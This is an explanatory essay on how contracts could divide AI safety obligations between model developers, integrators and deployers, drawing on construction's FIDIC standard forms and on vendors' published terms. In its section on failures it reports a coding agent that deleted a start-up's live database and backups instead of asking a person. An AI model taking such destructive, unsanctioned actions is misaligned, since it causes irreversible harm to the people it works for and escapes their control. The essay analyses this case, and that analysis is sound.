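# Dividing safety obligations between AI model developers and deployers by contract, with construction's standard forms as the model

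## Who is involved in an AI product, and why is responsibility for its failures unclear?

Few organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) train it themselves. One company trains a model, another builds a product on it, and a third uses the product on its own patients, customers or case files. When the product fails, the contracts between these companies largely determine who has to fix it and who bears the loss. The construction industry has faced a similar problem for much longer, and usually handles it with a standard form, a published set of contract terms written by an industry body. The parties adopt the terms whole and add the details of their project in a schedule. The question is how far AI companies could divide responsibility for safety in the same way.

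### The chain, and what each party controls

The developer trains the model, which sets its weights, the very large collection of numbers that determines its output. As a rule, only the developer can alter them. A cloud host supplies the computers on which the model runs, and often the storage around it. An integrator builds a product on the model. It writes the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before every user's message), connects tools such as a function that looks up an appointment, and chooses the data the product can draw on. The deployer is the organisation that uses the product in its own work, and its staff or customers are the users. Third parties are people harmed by a failure who signed none of the contracts. A hospital patient can be both a user and a third party.

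| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, test results, known weaknesses | Weights, built-in refusals, which versions stay available |
| Cloud host | Traffic, access logs, storage | Access rules, backups, how deletion works |
| Integrator | System prompt, tools, connected data, its own tests | All of these, and the choice of model |
| Deployer | The setting, the staff, what happens afterwards | Which tasks the product does, who checks it, whether it stays on |
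| User | One exchange at a time | Whether to act on the answer |
| Third party | The harm, sometimes | Nothing |

The names for these parties vary between texts. The EU's AI Act calls the developer a "provider", while *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for the integrator and "user" for the organisation at the end of the chain. A contract that uses any of these terms should define them.

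Reed and colleagues point out that developers know their models' limitations but not how anyone will use them, and that the organisation that best understands the use may never hear of a weakness found earlier in the supply chain. This happens, they say, because suppliers keep what they know confidential, a supplier may not realise that it has created a risk, and some risks appear only when separately built parts start working together. A contractual duty to disclose deals with confidentiality, but it cannot make a supplier disclose what it does not know. The only remedy for risks that come from combining parts is for somebody to test the assembled product.

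The companies involved in AI products form a network with loops, in which one company can be a supplier in one relationship and a customer in the next. OpenAI, for instance, both develops models and runs a chatbot on them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) identified this pattern in a network of about 9,700 organisations, extracted from more than 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026. The search started from 36 large model developers, and public documents leave out private deals, so the map is better evidence of who supplies whom than of the terms.

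How a model reaches the product matters as much as how many firms are involved. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, distinguishes systems that an organisation builds in-house, systems that a supplier builds or adjusts for one customer, and systems that rely on another company's API (application programming interface, which lets software call a model that stays on someone else's servers). With an API, the developer can replace the model without anyone further down the chain changing anything.

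### Four places where a failure can start

An AI product can fail because another company changed its model. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that uses one company's speech-to-text model to transcribe doctors' notes and another company's model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The transcripts go into the patient records, which the sepsis model reads. The speech company then ships an update that is better overall but worse at a few medical terms when doctors with certain accents say them. In some hospitals the sepsis warnings get worse and doctors respond too slowly to patients at high risk. Several hospitals drop the sepsis product, although its maker had changed nothing. The paper compares this case to a real failure of ordinary software, a faulty update from the security company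 CrowdStrike that stranded millions of air travellers in July 2024 and led Delta to sue for hundreds of millions of dollars.

Air Canada's chatbot dispute may be an example of an integration failure. The chatbot misinformed customers about the airline's own policies, and the airline contested its liability. Developers don't train general models on one airline's current rules, so whoever builds the chatbot has to supply them and keep them up to date. Little is public about how this chatbot worked, so attributing the error to integration is an inference. A clearer, hypothetical example is a shop that buys a customer-service chatbot from a vendor and finds that the underlying model refuses ordinary questions about cleaning products or BB guns. The model behaves as its developer intended, but the vendor put it into a setting where that behaviour is wrong. A few hours of testing with real customer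 questions would have exposed the problem.

Failures in use can arise from a well-known weakness in the product. West Midlands Police, in England, used intelligence about an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham to help justify a ban on Maccabi supporters at a match in Birmingham in November 2025. The earlier match never took place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told MPs that the force did not use AI. He later told them that the match came from Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose assistant, according to the press report in the AI Incident Database's *West Midlands Police Reportedly Relied on Erroneous Copilot-Generated Intelligence* (2026). Copilot invented the match, so Microsoft's product contributed to the failure. But anyone with a list of past matches could have caught the error, and only the force could require someone to check. The corrections also came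 from the force, where Guildford's successor suspended Copilot and ordered training, according to The Jewish Chronicle.

Responsibility is hardest to assign when several parties' choices combine. In April 2026 PocketOS, a start-up that sells software to car rental firms, lost its live database in nine seconds. It was using Cursor, a coding agent (a product that carries out programming tasks on its own), running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and it stored its data with the cloud host Railway. According to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS Production Database Was Reportedly Deleted by Cursor AI Agent* (2026), the agent encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task in a test environment and deleted a storage volume on Railway instead of asking a person. The same command wiped the backups. The outage lasted 30 hours and also affected the rental firms, according to the OECD's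 *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

Any one of four changes would have reduced or prevented the loss of PocketOS's database. The model could have stopped to ask, Cursor could have required confirmation before a destructive command, Railway could have kept the backups out of that command's reach, and PocketOS could have kept the agent away from live systems. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, stresses the last of these. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed "systemic failures" at his suppliers. Railway eventually recovered the data and extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours, while Tom's Hardware, in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, noted no comparable statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Railway, the host, was the company that could repair the damage, though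 it had not given the agent its task or its access. Contracts therefore need to treat causing a failure and being able to undo it as separate matters.

### An invented example: the hospital group

In this invented example, a hospital group pays an integrator $2 million a year for an assistant that answers patients' messages. The integrator pays a developer $600,000 a year for the underlying model. After the developer replaces the model version, the assistant begins giving patients wrong advice about stopping their medicines before surgery. With a blood thinner, for example, stopping too late risks bleeding and stopping too early risks a clot. The loss is $5 million.

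The hospital group can say that the assistant it paid for worked and then stopped working. The integrator can say that it did not change its prompt, tools or data. The developer can say that it sells a general model, that the new version may well be better at most tasks, and that a company selling to hospitals should test each version on medical questions. Both suppliers can add that the hospital let software give instructions to surgical patients without a nurse reading them. These arguments are all reasonable, and they can all be true at once. Hopkins and colleagues call the general condition "diffused responsibility". The downstream firm blames the supplier's update, the supplier blames the way the firm built on it, few records exist to settle the matter, and the injured person goes from one support desk to the next.

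The size of the loss makes agreement harder. It is two and a half times what the integrator earns from the hospital in a year and more than eight times what the developer earns from the integrator, so the developer has reason to resist carrying all of it.

Where the contracts don't settle who is liable, general law applies, but it protects some parties better than others. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that explains how English law applies to new technology, published a statement on AI harms in July 2026. According to Tom Whittaker's summary in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a careless user of AI is likely to be liable in negligence for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of a narrowly targeted application. The developer of a general-purpose model is usually not liable for uses that it could not foresee or that others did not test enough. On that reading, patients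 in the invented case would seek compensation mainly from the hospital and the integrator. The hospital may also struggle to recover its own financial losses from the developer, because it has no contract with the developer. The law firm Pinsent Masons, quoting the Taskforce's draft, explains that English law recognises no liability for purely economic harm without a "special relationship", which generally means a contract.

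### What a contract can do

The Taskforce considers that contract will generally be the main way to divide liability within the chain, and that AI poses no special difficulty for contract law. A contract can do five things for the hospital group.

A contract can assign duties, such as which company must test a new model version on questions about medicines and which must keep the old version running until the testing is done. It can set a standard specific enough to test, such as an agreed set of surgical questions with a limit on wrong answers. It can require the developer to warn the integrator, and the integrator to warn the hospital, before the version changes. Brown argues that reports must also go back up the supply chain, to whichever supplier is best placed to fix the fault. A contract can shift losses through a warranty (a promise that something is true), an indemnity (a promise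 to cover another party's loss from a stated cause) or a cap on what one side can owe the other. It can also choose who settles disputes, which could be a court, an arbitrator or a neutral expert who already knows the product.

Hopkins and colleagues sort responses to harm into recourse (stopping it), repair, reparation (compensation) and prevention. They argue that any response must be achievable, and that the necessary parties must accept it or be compelled to. A contract can secure that acceptance before anyone knows who will be at fault. It does less to make a response achievable, since a developer that has deleted an old model version cannot restore it, even if it promised to.

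A hospital's bargaining power limits the terms it can get. Hopkins and colleagues consider their sepsis case under different market structures. If one firm controls all the models, a hospital may have to give up the whole bundle to avoid one bad component. In a market of many small suppliers, it can switch sepsis products freely, but the new one may depend on the same faulty transcripts.

### Why compare AI with construction

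Many firms work on a large building, as they do on an AI product. The employer, who orders and pays for the works, deals with a contractor, who relies on subcontractors and suppliers the employer may never meet. The work is often too technical for the employer to judge without help. Defects are hidden behind plaster or under the ground and appear years later, much as one kind of bad answer is hard to spot among thousands of good ones. The firms also have to keep working together while they argue about money. Standard construction contracts divide the risks clause by clause and provide ways to settle disputes before the work is finished.

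In *Standardising Technology's Contractual Relationships and Alternative Dispute Resolution* (2020), Chelsea Pollard of the Asian International Arbitration Centre (AIAC) in Kuala Lumpur proposed that the technology industry model its contracts and dispute resolution on construction's. Pollard argued that software and construction projects have similar disputes over late payment, delay and extensions of time, between parties who are likely to have a continuing relationship and sometimes have several projects running at once. Pollard also argued that familiar terms would reduce disagreement over what a clause means. The industry would adopt the neutral person or panel used in the forms published by FIDIC, the International Federation of Consulting Engineers, who is in place for the length of the contract and can give interim decisions so that work continues. Pollard concedes that several compulsory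 layers of dispute resolution can take time and trip up parties who do not know the steps. Pollard assumes that construction's forms have succeeded, without giving figures, and writes mainly about delay and payment in custom software projects, with little discussion of safety.

The International Bar Association's *Are standard form construction contracts fit for the ‘Smart Infrastructure’* (2023) compared FIDIC's Yellow Book with large IT contracts and found that construction's forms, as they stood, were unfit for structures with digital systems built in. So construction's forms may also need to borrow from IT contracts.

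Pollard's proposal led to the AIAC's *Software Development Contract*, a standard form launched in November 2021. It contains many of the mechanisms used in construction contracts. The software company must work to good industry practice and pass agreed tests, changes need a signed variation, and a company that waits more than 14 days to give notice of a claim for extra time or money loses the claim. The form has no standing neutral, and the parties to a dispute negotiate for 14 days and then go to arbitration. In the AIAC's *Newsletter #03* (2021), Lim Teik Han, a software consultant on the committee behind the form, warned about agreed standards, saying that in practice the parties fairly often fill in the specifications after the development work.

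The form would leave the hospital group with two gaps. The main contract runs until the customer accepts the finished software, after which a warranty period and an optional maintenance agreement take over. This works for software that stays as built until the customer orders a change, but much less well for an assistant whose model can be changed a year after acceptance by a company that never signed the form. The form also allows licensed components to come with the licensor's own standard terms, so the hospital could end up with whatever terms the developer had written for the model, which was the part that failed.

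## What do AI contracts say today about safety and failure?

In the hospital example, the integrator would normally buy access to the model on the developer's published standard terms for business customers. Customers accept these terms by clicking a button, signing an order form or starting to use the service. Some large customers negotiate changes, but for a small integrator the published terms are probably the whole contract.

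### The main business terms

OpenAI sells to businesses under a Services Agreement issued in May 2025 and revised with effect from 1 January 2026. The revision keeps the liability cap, the exclusion of indirect losses and the rules on notice of reduced service, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' published terms and last captured the agreement on 21 October 2026. ConductAtlas also reports that Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* have applied since 17 June 2025. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, sells access to models from Amazon and other developers under a general customer agreement last updated on 1 June 2026. Google has separate terms for its Gemini API, cloud platform and office software.

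| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AWS | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of quality | Service matches its documentation; none on accuracy | None | None | Warns that output may be inaccurate (office software) |
| Who checks the output | Customer alone | Customer, who must also warn its users | Customer answers for all use under its account | Customer; a person must oversee high-stakes decisions |
| Cap on liability | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees for the service at fault | 12 months' fees, or supplying the service again (Gemini API) |
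| Developer covers | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims, for Amazon's own AI services | Intellectual property claims, for listed paid services |
| Customer covers | Claims related to its application, its content or its breach | Claims over its inputs or forbidden uses | Claims over any use of the services | Claims over its data and applications (cloud) |
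| Change or withdrawal | Notice if an update materially reduces functionality | 30 days' notice to end the contract; can suspend at once in listed cases | 12 months' notice before dropping a material function, with exceptions | Can suspend for a policy breach not fixed in 24 hours (cloud) |

OpenAI makes the only firm promise of quality in the table, warranting that its services will match their documentation "in all material respects". This helps a customer if a documented function stops working, but does little for a hospital whose patients get wrong advice, because OpenAI also refuses to guarantee that it will correct defects or that content will be accurate. Anthropic and AWS supply their services "as is", meaning that the buyer accepts them with their faults. Google states in its office-software terms, quoted in Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity*, that it does not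 design generated output to meet a customer's legal or regulatory obligations.

Anthropic's terms put the duty to check outputs on the customer, who must decide whether they suit its purpose and where a person should review them. The customer must also tell its own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them independently. In the hospital example, the integrator would have to pass on that warning. But a patient who wants to check when to stop taking a blood thinner will probably phone the hospital, which bought the assistant to answer that kind of question.

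All four companies limit what they can owe to about a year's fees, which would be $600,000 in the hospital example. ConductAtlas quotes Google's version for the Gemini API, which lets Google supply the service again instead of paying. OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS also exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. These limits mostly protect the customer against the developer's claims as well.

The customer's indemnity is a large exception to the cap. Under the May 2025 agreement, a customer must cover all of OpenAI's costs from any third party's claim related to the customer's application. The clause has no exception for a claim that began with OpenAI's own update. If a patient sued a developer that used this wording, the integrator would have to pay for the developer's defence and any damages, even though the integrator had changed nothing. AWS requires a similar indemnity for claims about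 the customer's use of its services. According to an automated summary by ConductAtlas, Google Cloud customers must defend Google when someone sues over their data or applications. Anthropic's customers have a narrower duty to cover claims about the data they put in and about uses that break Anthropic's rules, except to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own breach of contract or violation of law.

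### When the developer changes or withdraws a model

The hospital's trouble began with a new model version. OpenAI reserves the right to update its services periodically. If an update "materially reduces" what the service can do, OpenAI emails the customer, who has five business days to decide whether to leave and must then give thirty days' notice. An update that improves the model on most tasks but makes it worse at questions about surgery may not count as a reduction, and OpenAI would then not have to send the email. Even if it does count, five days is little time to find the problem, and a customer who finds it can end the contract but has no right to keep the old version. Developers commonly offer dated versions of a model that customers can stay on for a while, but Anthropic's main terms and OpenAI's agreement contain no promise to keep one running for a set period.

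AWS promises more. It gives at least twelve months' notice before it discontinues a material function that a customer is using, unless an emergency, a legal duty or an intellectual property dispute forces it to act sooner. Because this promise concerns discontinued functions, it does not clearly cover a model that remains available but gives worse answers. AWS's separate service terms (AWS, 2026) treat other developers' models as third-party content, which customers use on those developers' terms. AWS can discontinue its Claude Platform, which gives customers access to Anthropic's models, at any time, and must give prior notice only where practicable.

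A supplier can also withdraw a model within hours. On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic switched off that model and Claude Mythos 5 for all its customers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government had ordered it that afternoon to cut off every foreign national, and it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. Anthropic's terms allow it to suspend a service that the law prohibits it from providing, and they exclude liability for the customer's resulting losses. The law firm Mishcon de Reya writes in *Who pulls the plug* (2026) that most agreements with AI suppliers contain broad rights of this kind, and it advises customers to find out what remedies they have.

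An integrator can avoid this risk with an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights for download. The integrator runs its own copy, so the developer cannot replace or withdraw it. But the integrator then has to find and fix faults itself. If the model was free, a liability cap set at the fees paid would be zero.

### Acceptable use policies

An acceptable use policy lists the uses a developer forbids, and the contract binds customers to it. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, coded every line of 30 developers' policies and found 127 distinct restrictions. Among developers of closed models, Anthropic had the most restrictions, with 69, while OpenAI had 46 and some start-ups had about 15. Of the 30 policies, 26 prohibited disinformation, 26 prohibited harassment, and eight restricted medical advice. The counts date from April 2024, and developers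 have since rewritten many of these policies, so the counts are better evidence of how much policies vary than of any company's current rules.

Providers' policies differ on uses like the hospital's assistant. A 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbade customers to use the service in clinical practice or to provide medical advice. An integrator that built the assistant under those terms would have been in breach from the first day. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, are looser. OpenAI does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and it leaves customers responsible for following the law when they use them in healthcare. The integrator could argue that telling a patient when to stop a medicine is administration rather than treatment, but a court might disagree. Google's use policy also requires human oversight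 of high-stakes automated decisions, including in healthcare, according to an automated summary by ConductAtlas.

Such a policy can reduce harm if a customer reads it and changes its plans. It also shifts risk to customers, who can lose access and may have to indemnify the developer if they break the policy. Klyman found that developers alone decide what counts as acceptable and rarely publish how they enforce their rules. Strict enforcement can also shut out researchers and block beneficial uses.

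Acceptable use policies are hardest to enforce for open-weight models. Klyman's sample includes one such model, Meta's Llama 2, whose licence incorporates an acceptable use policy. More than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, used that licence. A developer that hosts its own model can limit a customer's queries or close the account. Meta cannot do either for a copy on somebody else's computer, so it would have to discover the misuse and then enforce the licence in court.

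### When the customer delegates to an agent

Contracts for coding tools cover products that can act on their own. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents for nine coding tools, including ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Replit, as they stood in February 2026. Two researchers independently coded the clauses for ownership, responsibility and liability, data use, and how each company wrote about delegated work, then discussed the ambiguous clauses until they agreed.

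Treude found that every company's terms give users ownership of what the tool produces and make them responsible for whether it is correct, lawful and safe to use. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, makes users fully responsible for Copilot's suggestions. The companies differ on other terms, especially indemnities. Replit requires users to cover any loss it suffers because of their use of its platform. Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, requires them to cover claims about unauthorised use, breaches of law and the content they submit. OpenAI itself offers some business customers an indemnity for output.

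Treude finds that the documents treat delegation to an agent as ordinary use. If an agent plans a task, runs twenty commands and deletes something, the user is as responsible as for a line of code they read and accepted. On that approach, PocketOS would be responsible for its agent's deletion of its database. Treude argues that this made sense when the tools completed a programmer's lines, but fits less well as agents do more without supervision, since the user's duty to check assumes that the user can. The companies also rarely mention these duties in the product, so many programmers see them only when they open an account.

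The study covers mostly consumer terms and terms for particular tools. For Anthropic, Treude used the consumer terms, which cap the company's liability at the greater of $100 and the amount paid. For Amazon, the study used only a 2023 service level agreement, a type of document that normally deals with uptime. Business customers get more protection, including a cap that grows with their spending, an indemnity for copyright claims and, from OpenAI, the warranty about documentation.

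The newer terms are no better for businesses on delegation, though. OpenAI's November 2026 service terms make customers responsible for the actions that its agents take on their behalf. Customers must also supply "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", including clear instructions, limits and a review of what the agent did. These are sensible duties for a deployer, but OpenAI accepts none of its own in that clause, such as making the agent ask before it deletes data.

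### Terms further down the chain, and negotiated contracts

The hospital signs with the integrator and may never see the developer's terms. The developer's restrictions can be passed on to it without the protections the integrator gets. IPsoft, a company that sells AI software to businesses, published terms in December 2024 under which it gave no indemnity for output that infringes someone's copyright, told customers to verify everything and required them to accept the terms of its own suppliers. OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS promise their indemnities to the customer and, in Anthropic's and AWS's case, to its staff, but not to the customer's own customers.

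Published terms show only the developer's opening position, so better evidence on negotiated contracts would help. The most widely quoted figures come from TermScout, a contract-data company, and CodeX, Stanford's centre for law and technology, in March 2025. As listed on stateofai.pages.dev, 88% of AI vendors cap their own liability, 33% offer an indemnity for intellectual property and 17% of contracts include a warranty that the product will match its documentation. The website does not give the number of contracts or indicate whether customers had negotiated any. It also gives Anthropic's cap as the greater of six months' fees or $100, while Anthropic's published terms set it at twelve months' fees, perhaps because the site used an older version. The figures are consistent with the developers' published terms, but they provide little evidence of what a determined hospital group could negotiate.

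### Why developers insure customers against copyright claims

By the end of 2023, Microsoft, Adobe, OpenAI, IBM, Google and Anthropic offered some protection against intellectual property claims over AI output, generally only to paying customers, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Google Cloud also covers claims over the data it used for training. Developers have since widened this cover. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows that AWS extended its indemnity to three more services on 20 August 2026, including its DevOps Agent and Security Agent. AWS will defend a customer without any cap if the DevOps Agent copies somebody's code, but its general agreement excludes liability for the value of the lost content if the agent deletes the customer's database.

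Several things probably explain the difference. Software companies already knew this type of indemnity, and AWS's general agreement includes one for its ordinary cloud services. The developer also chose the training data, which customers cannot inspect, so a customer worried about copyright had no way to judge the risk. A successful claim over training data would threaten every sale the developer makes, so it has a reason to want control of the defence, which it gets in exchange for the indemnity. Finally, OpenAI can limit the damage from such a claim by buying a licence, modifying the service, or ending the contract and refunding unused payments, but it has no equivalent remedy for a patient who bled during surgery.

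Harmful behaviour is harder to price because the loss depends on how the model is used. A wrong sentence about a blood thinner does no harm in a quiz but may kill a hospital patient. One faulty model version could also injure people at many customers at once, leading to separate claims with different facts.

This explanation is incomplete because copyright risk also depends on how the customer uses the model. A customer can ask for a copy of a famous song, so developers attach conditions to their indemnities. OpenAI withdraws its output indemnity if the customer knew or should have known that the output infringed, ignored OpenAI's filters or safety features, had no right to the input, or modified the output. AWS has seven exclusions and requires customers to keep enough records to show that they qualify. Google's conditions include paying for the service and stopping use after a complaint,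 according to the wording in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*, and Google Cloud limits the cover to generally available versions of its models. A developer could offer a safety indemnity in the same way, to customers that left the safeguards on, kept logs and stayed within an agreed use, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms contain no such offer.

The conditions also narrow the copyright indemnity for integrators. OpenAI excludes output used "in combination with products or services" from other suppliers, and Anthropic excludes claims to the extent that they arise from such a combination. An integrator's product is such a combination, so OpenAI's wording, read literally, could exclude much of what the integrator sells.

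### The argument over whether these terms are fair

Developers have a reasonable case for these terms. They do not know whether a given request comes from a novelist or a surgical ward. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so no developer can promise that every answer will be right. Customers also pay the same published rate for low-risk and high-risk work. If a developer accepted liability for hospital-sized claims, it would have to raise that rate for everyone, and low-risk customers would help pay for the high-risk ones. Anthropic's customers agree in the contract that the limits on liability are an essential basis of the bargain.

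Customers can answer that developers see more than this suggests. AWS may run automated abuse detection on requests to the models it hosts. Anthropic can require customers to explain how they use the service, and it kept their Fable data for 30 days to catch attempts to get around its safeguards. Monitoring for abuse is different from knowing that a hospital has started using the model to send patients instructions before surgery, but a developer could ask a customer to declare that use and then test for it.

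A developer could promise a level of performance even though a model's answers vary randomly. Manufacturers of many products agree to a maximum rate of defects, and a developer could similarly agree to a maximum number of wrong answers on a fixed set of questions, measured over enough attempts, though it could not honestly agree to zero. The developer's objection to such promises is strongest for uses it has never tested and weakest for its own updates, which it controls completely and the customer cannot inspect in advance.

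The argument about price supports offering more than one price. OpenAI already sells a separate product, ChatGPT for Healthcare, though it still tells users to verify the output and not to rely mainly on it for decisions about patients. A hospital might pay more for notice of changes, a tested version and a higher liability cap. Developers may doubt that enough customers would pay what these terms cost to provide, and no public figures settle the question.

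### What the terms leave open in the hospital example

Suppose the integrator bought the model on terms like OpenAI's or Anthropic's and passed similar ones on to the hospital group. When patients received the wrong advice about stopping their medicines, these questions would still have no clear answer:

- Did the developer have to give warning before it replaced the model version? On OpenAI's wording that depends on whether the change "materially" reduced functionality, and any warning would go to the integrator. Nobody would have to tell the hospital.
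- Who had to test the new version on questions about surgery, and how long should the old version have stayed available while they did it? A general duty to evaluate output does not set a date or a list of questions.
- How many wrong answers would put a supplier in breach?
- Once one patient had received bad advice, who had to switch the assistant off, trace the other patients and preserve the records?
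- How should the $5 million be divided if the developer, the integrator and the hospital each contributed to the loss?
- Who decides? The developer and the integrator would have agreed to arbitrate against each other in private. The hospital is not a party to that agreement, so its own claim against the integrator could go to a different tribunal, which might reach a different conclusion about the same update.

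## How does a standard construction contract divide risk?

Construction contracts settle questions like the hospital group's before work begins. In a FIDIC contract, FIDIC's General Conditions divide the risks between employer and contractor, and the parties write Particular Conditions to adapt that division to their project. A bidder who knows the General Conditions can therefore see what is unusual about a job by reading the changes.

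### Which party should carry a risk

The usual rule gives each risk to the party best able to control, bear or insure it. The best-known version comes from Max Abrahamson, who set it out in the journal of the British Tunnelling Society in 1973 and 1974. The Construction Industry Research and Information Association adopted it in a 1978 report on tunnelling contracts, according to HHQ's *Risk Management and Risk Allocation in Construction Contracts*. Baker, Hill and Hakim (2020), in *Allocation of Risk in Construction Contracts*, a guide from the law firm White & Case, list five grounds on which Abrahamson would give a risk to a party:

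- The party can control the risk.
- The party can transfer the risk, for example by insuring it, and this is the most economical way to deal with it.
- Most of the economic benefit of controlling the risk goes to that party.
- Placing the risk there is efficient, for instance because it improves planning, incentives or innovation.
- The loss falls on that party first, and there is no good reason to spend money moving it.

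Nael Bunni, a later writer on FIDIC's forms, reduced these to four questions: who can best control the risk or its consequences, who can best foresee it, who can best bear it, and who ultimately gains or loses most if it happens. Because the first question includes consequences, it can point to a company like Railway, which did not set off the loss of PocketOS's database but could repair it.

These tests can assign the same risk to different parties. A small welding firm controls the quality of its welds, but it could not pay for a collapsed bridge. Some risks, such as earthquakes, are outside anyone's control. Baker and colleagues accept that a "fair" allocation is subjective, and that the employer, who prepares the bid documents, usually makes the first choice. The principle is more useful for identifying a bad allocation, where a party bears a loss it cannot prevent, foresee or afford,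 than for choosing between two tolerable ones.

FIDIC treats Bunni's questions as the basis of a fair contract. It published five Golden Principles in 2019 because employers were changing its General Conditions so heavily that signed contracts lost their original balance. The principles require everyone's role to stay broadly as the General Conditions describe it and to suit the project (FIDIC, 2019). The parties must write their changes clearly and must not alter the balance of risk and reward. Time limits must be reasonable, and disputes must go to a dispute board before arbitration.

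FIDIC accepts some changes to its standard forms but not others. An employer using the Red Book, the form for works that the employer designs, may ask the contractor to design minor parts but not most of the works. It may not excuse the contractor from answering for its subcontractors. Parties remain free to sign whatever the law permits, and FIDIC objects only that calling a heavily altered contract a "FIDIC contract" is misleading. Baker and colleagues describe FIDIC's own 2017 editions as a re-balancing in favour of the employer, because they added an indemnity for faulty design.

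### The Red, Yellow and Silver Books

FIDIC's three main forms cover the same risks under mostly the same clause numbers, but divide them differently. The employer designs the works under the Red Book, and the contractor designs them under the Yellow Book. The Silver Book is for turnkey projects, in which the contractor hands over a facility ready to operate, usually for a fixed price. The table draws on Aceris Law's *Understanding Risk Allocation in FIDIC Construction Contracts* (2025) and on Baker and colleagues. Its typical disputes come from Hernández-García (2026), in *Mastering FIDIC in arbitration*.

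| | Red Book | Yellow Book | Silver Book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designs | Employer | Contractor, to the employer's performance requirements | Contractor |
| Price | Usually by measuring the work done | Lump sum | Fixed lump sum, with few adjustments |
| Unforeseeable physical conditions | Employer's risk | Employer's risk | Contractor's risk |
| Errors in the employer's site data | Employer's risk | Employer's risk | Contractor's risk, apart from certain data |
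| Who administers the contract | The Engineer | The Engineer | The employer or its representative |
| Typical disputes | Late drawings, design errors, access to the site | Failed performance tests, design faults | Unforeseen conditions, the limits of the contractor's risk |

The Silver Book suits an employer, or its lenders, who will pay for certainty about the final cost. FIDIC advises against it when bidders lack the time or information to check the employer's requirements and make their own estimates. An employer who wants the contractor to take the risk of unforeseeable ground conditions should use the Silver Book rather than the Yellow Book, so that bidders know what they are pricing.

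FIDIC published the current second editions in December 2017 and reprinted them with amendments in 2022. Thyne, in *Updating the FIDIC Rainbow Suite*, calls the reprints the definitive issue because they include earlier corrections. FIDIC said the changes would "come into effect" on 1 January 2023, but Howard Kennedy's *FIDIC 2022 Reprints* points out that only the parties can decide which version governs their contract. In January 2020, Baker and colleagues wrote that most FIDIC projects under way, and most disputes about them, still involved the 1999 forms. The clause numbers below refer to the 2017 editions.

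### Unforeseeable physical conditions (sub-clause 4.12)

Ground conditions are the classic construction risk. A contractor cannot dig up the whole site before bidding, and the employer has usually chosen the site. Sub-clause 4.12 of the Red and Yellow Books lets the contractor claim extra time and cost if it meets unforeseeable natural conditions, man-made obstructions or pollutants on the site, including underground and in the water. The sub-clause does not cover the weather.

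A condition is "unforeseeable" if an experienced contractor could not reasonably have foreseen it by the date 28 days before bids are due. What the actual contractor expected does not matter, so a firm gains nothing by failing to read the site data. The employer must hand over the relevant data it holds and is responsible for its correctness and completeness, while the contractor is responsible for interpreting it correctly.

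Courts have applied such tests strictly. In *Obrascon v Attorney General for Gibraltar* (2014), a contractor claimed under the Yellow Book for contaminated soil. The English court found that the contractor had met no more contamination than an experienced contractor could reasonably have foreseen, and the Court of Appeal agreed. A similar claim failed in *Atkins v Secretary of State for Transport* (2013), under a contract that used the test in the British NEC form. That test asks whether an event was so unlikely that it would have been unreasonable to allow for it. Atkins had found more potholes than it expected, but potholes were not unlikely enough to meet the test.

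Employers can make the boundary clearer. FIDIC's guidance offers wording that splits the cost of bad ground by percentage. It also suggests putting a baseline report of the ground conditions known before the bids into the contract, so that any argument can start from a document both sides have signed. In 2019 FIDIC and the International Tunnelling and Underground Space Association published a separate form for tunnels, the Emerald Book, which adapts the Yellow Book's allocation of risk to underground work.

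The Silver Book reverses the rule. The contractor "accepts total responsibility for having foreseen all difficulties" and cannot raise the price when one appears. National law may limit this. Baker and colleagues report strong doubts about whether German law would enforce it if the employer supplied incorrect information about the ground.

If the contract does not mention ground risk, who carries it depends on the country's law. The International Bar Association explains that the contractor carries it under English law and the employer does under German law. When a contract leaves out a risk, one party therefore still carries it, and the parties often don't know which of them it is.

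### Promising care and promising a result

A designer can promise to use reasonable skill and care, which means working as a competent member of the profession would. A designer who does so keeps the promise even if the building fails, so someone suing the designer has to prove a mistake. A stricter promise is that the finished works will be fit for a stated purpose. A designer who makes this promise is liable if they are not, however careful the work was.

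*MT Højgaard v E.ON* shows how much the difference can matter. The contractor, MT Højgaard (MTH), designed and installed the foundations for two offshore wind farms at Robin Rigg, in the Solway Firth between England and Scotland. In its technical requirements, E.ON told MTH to follow J101, an international standard for the design of offshore turbines. One value in a J101 formula was wrong by a factor of about ten, so calculations that followed the standard greatly overestimated the strength of the foundations. The foundations began to fail shortly after completion, and repairs cost €26.25 million.

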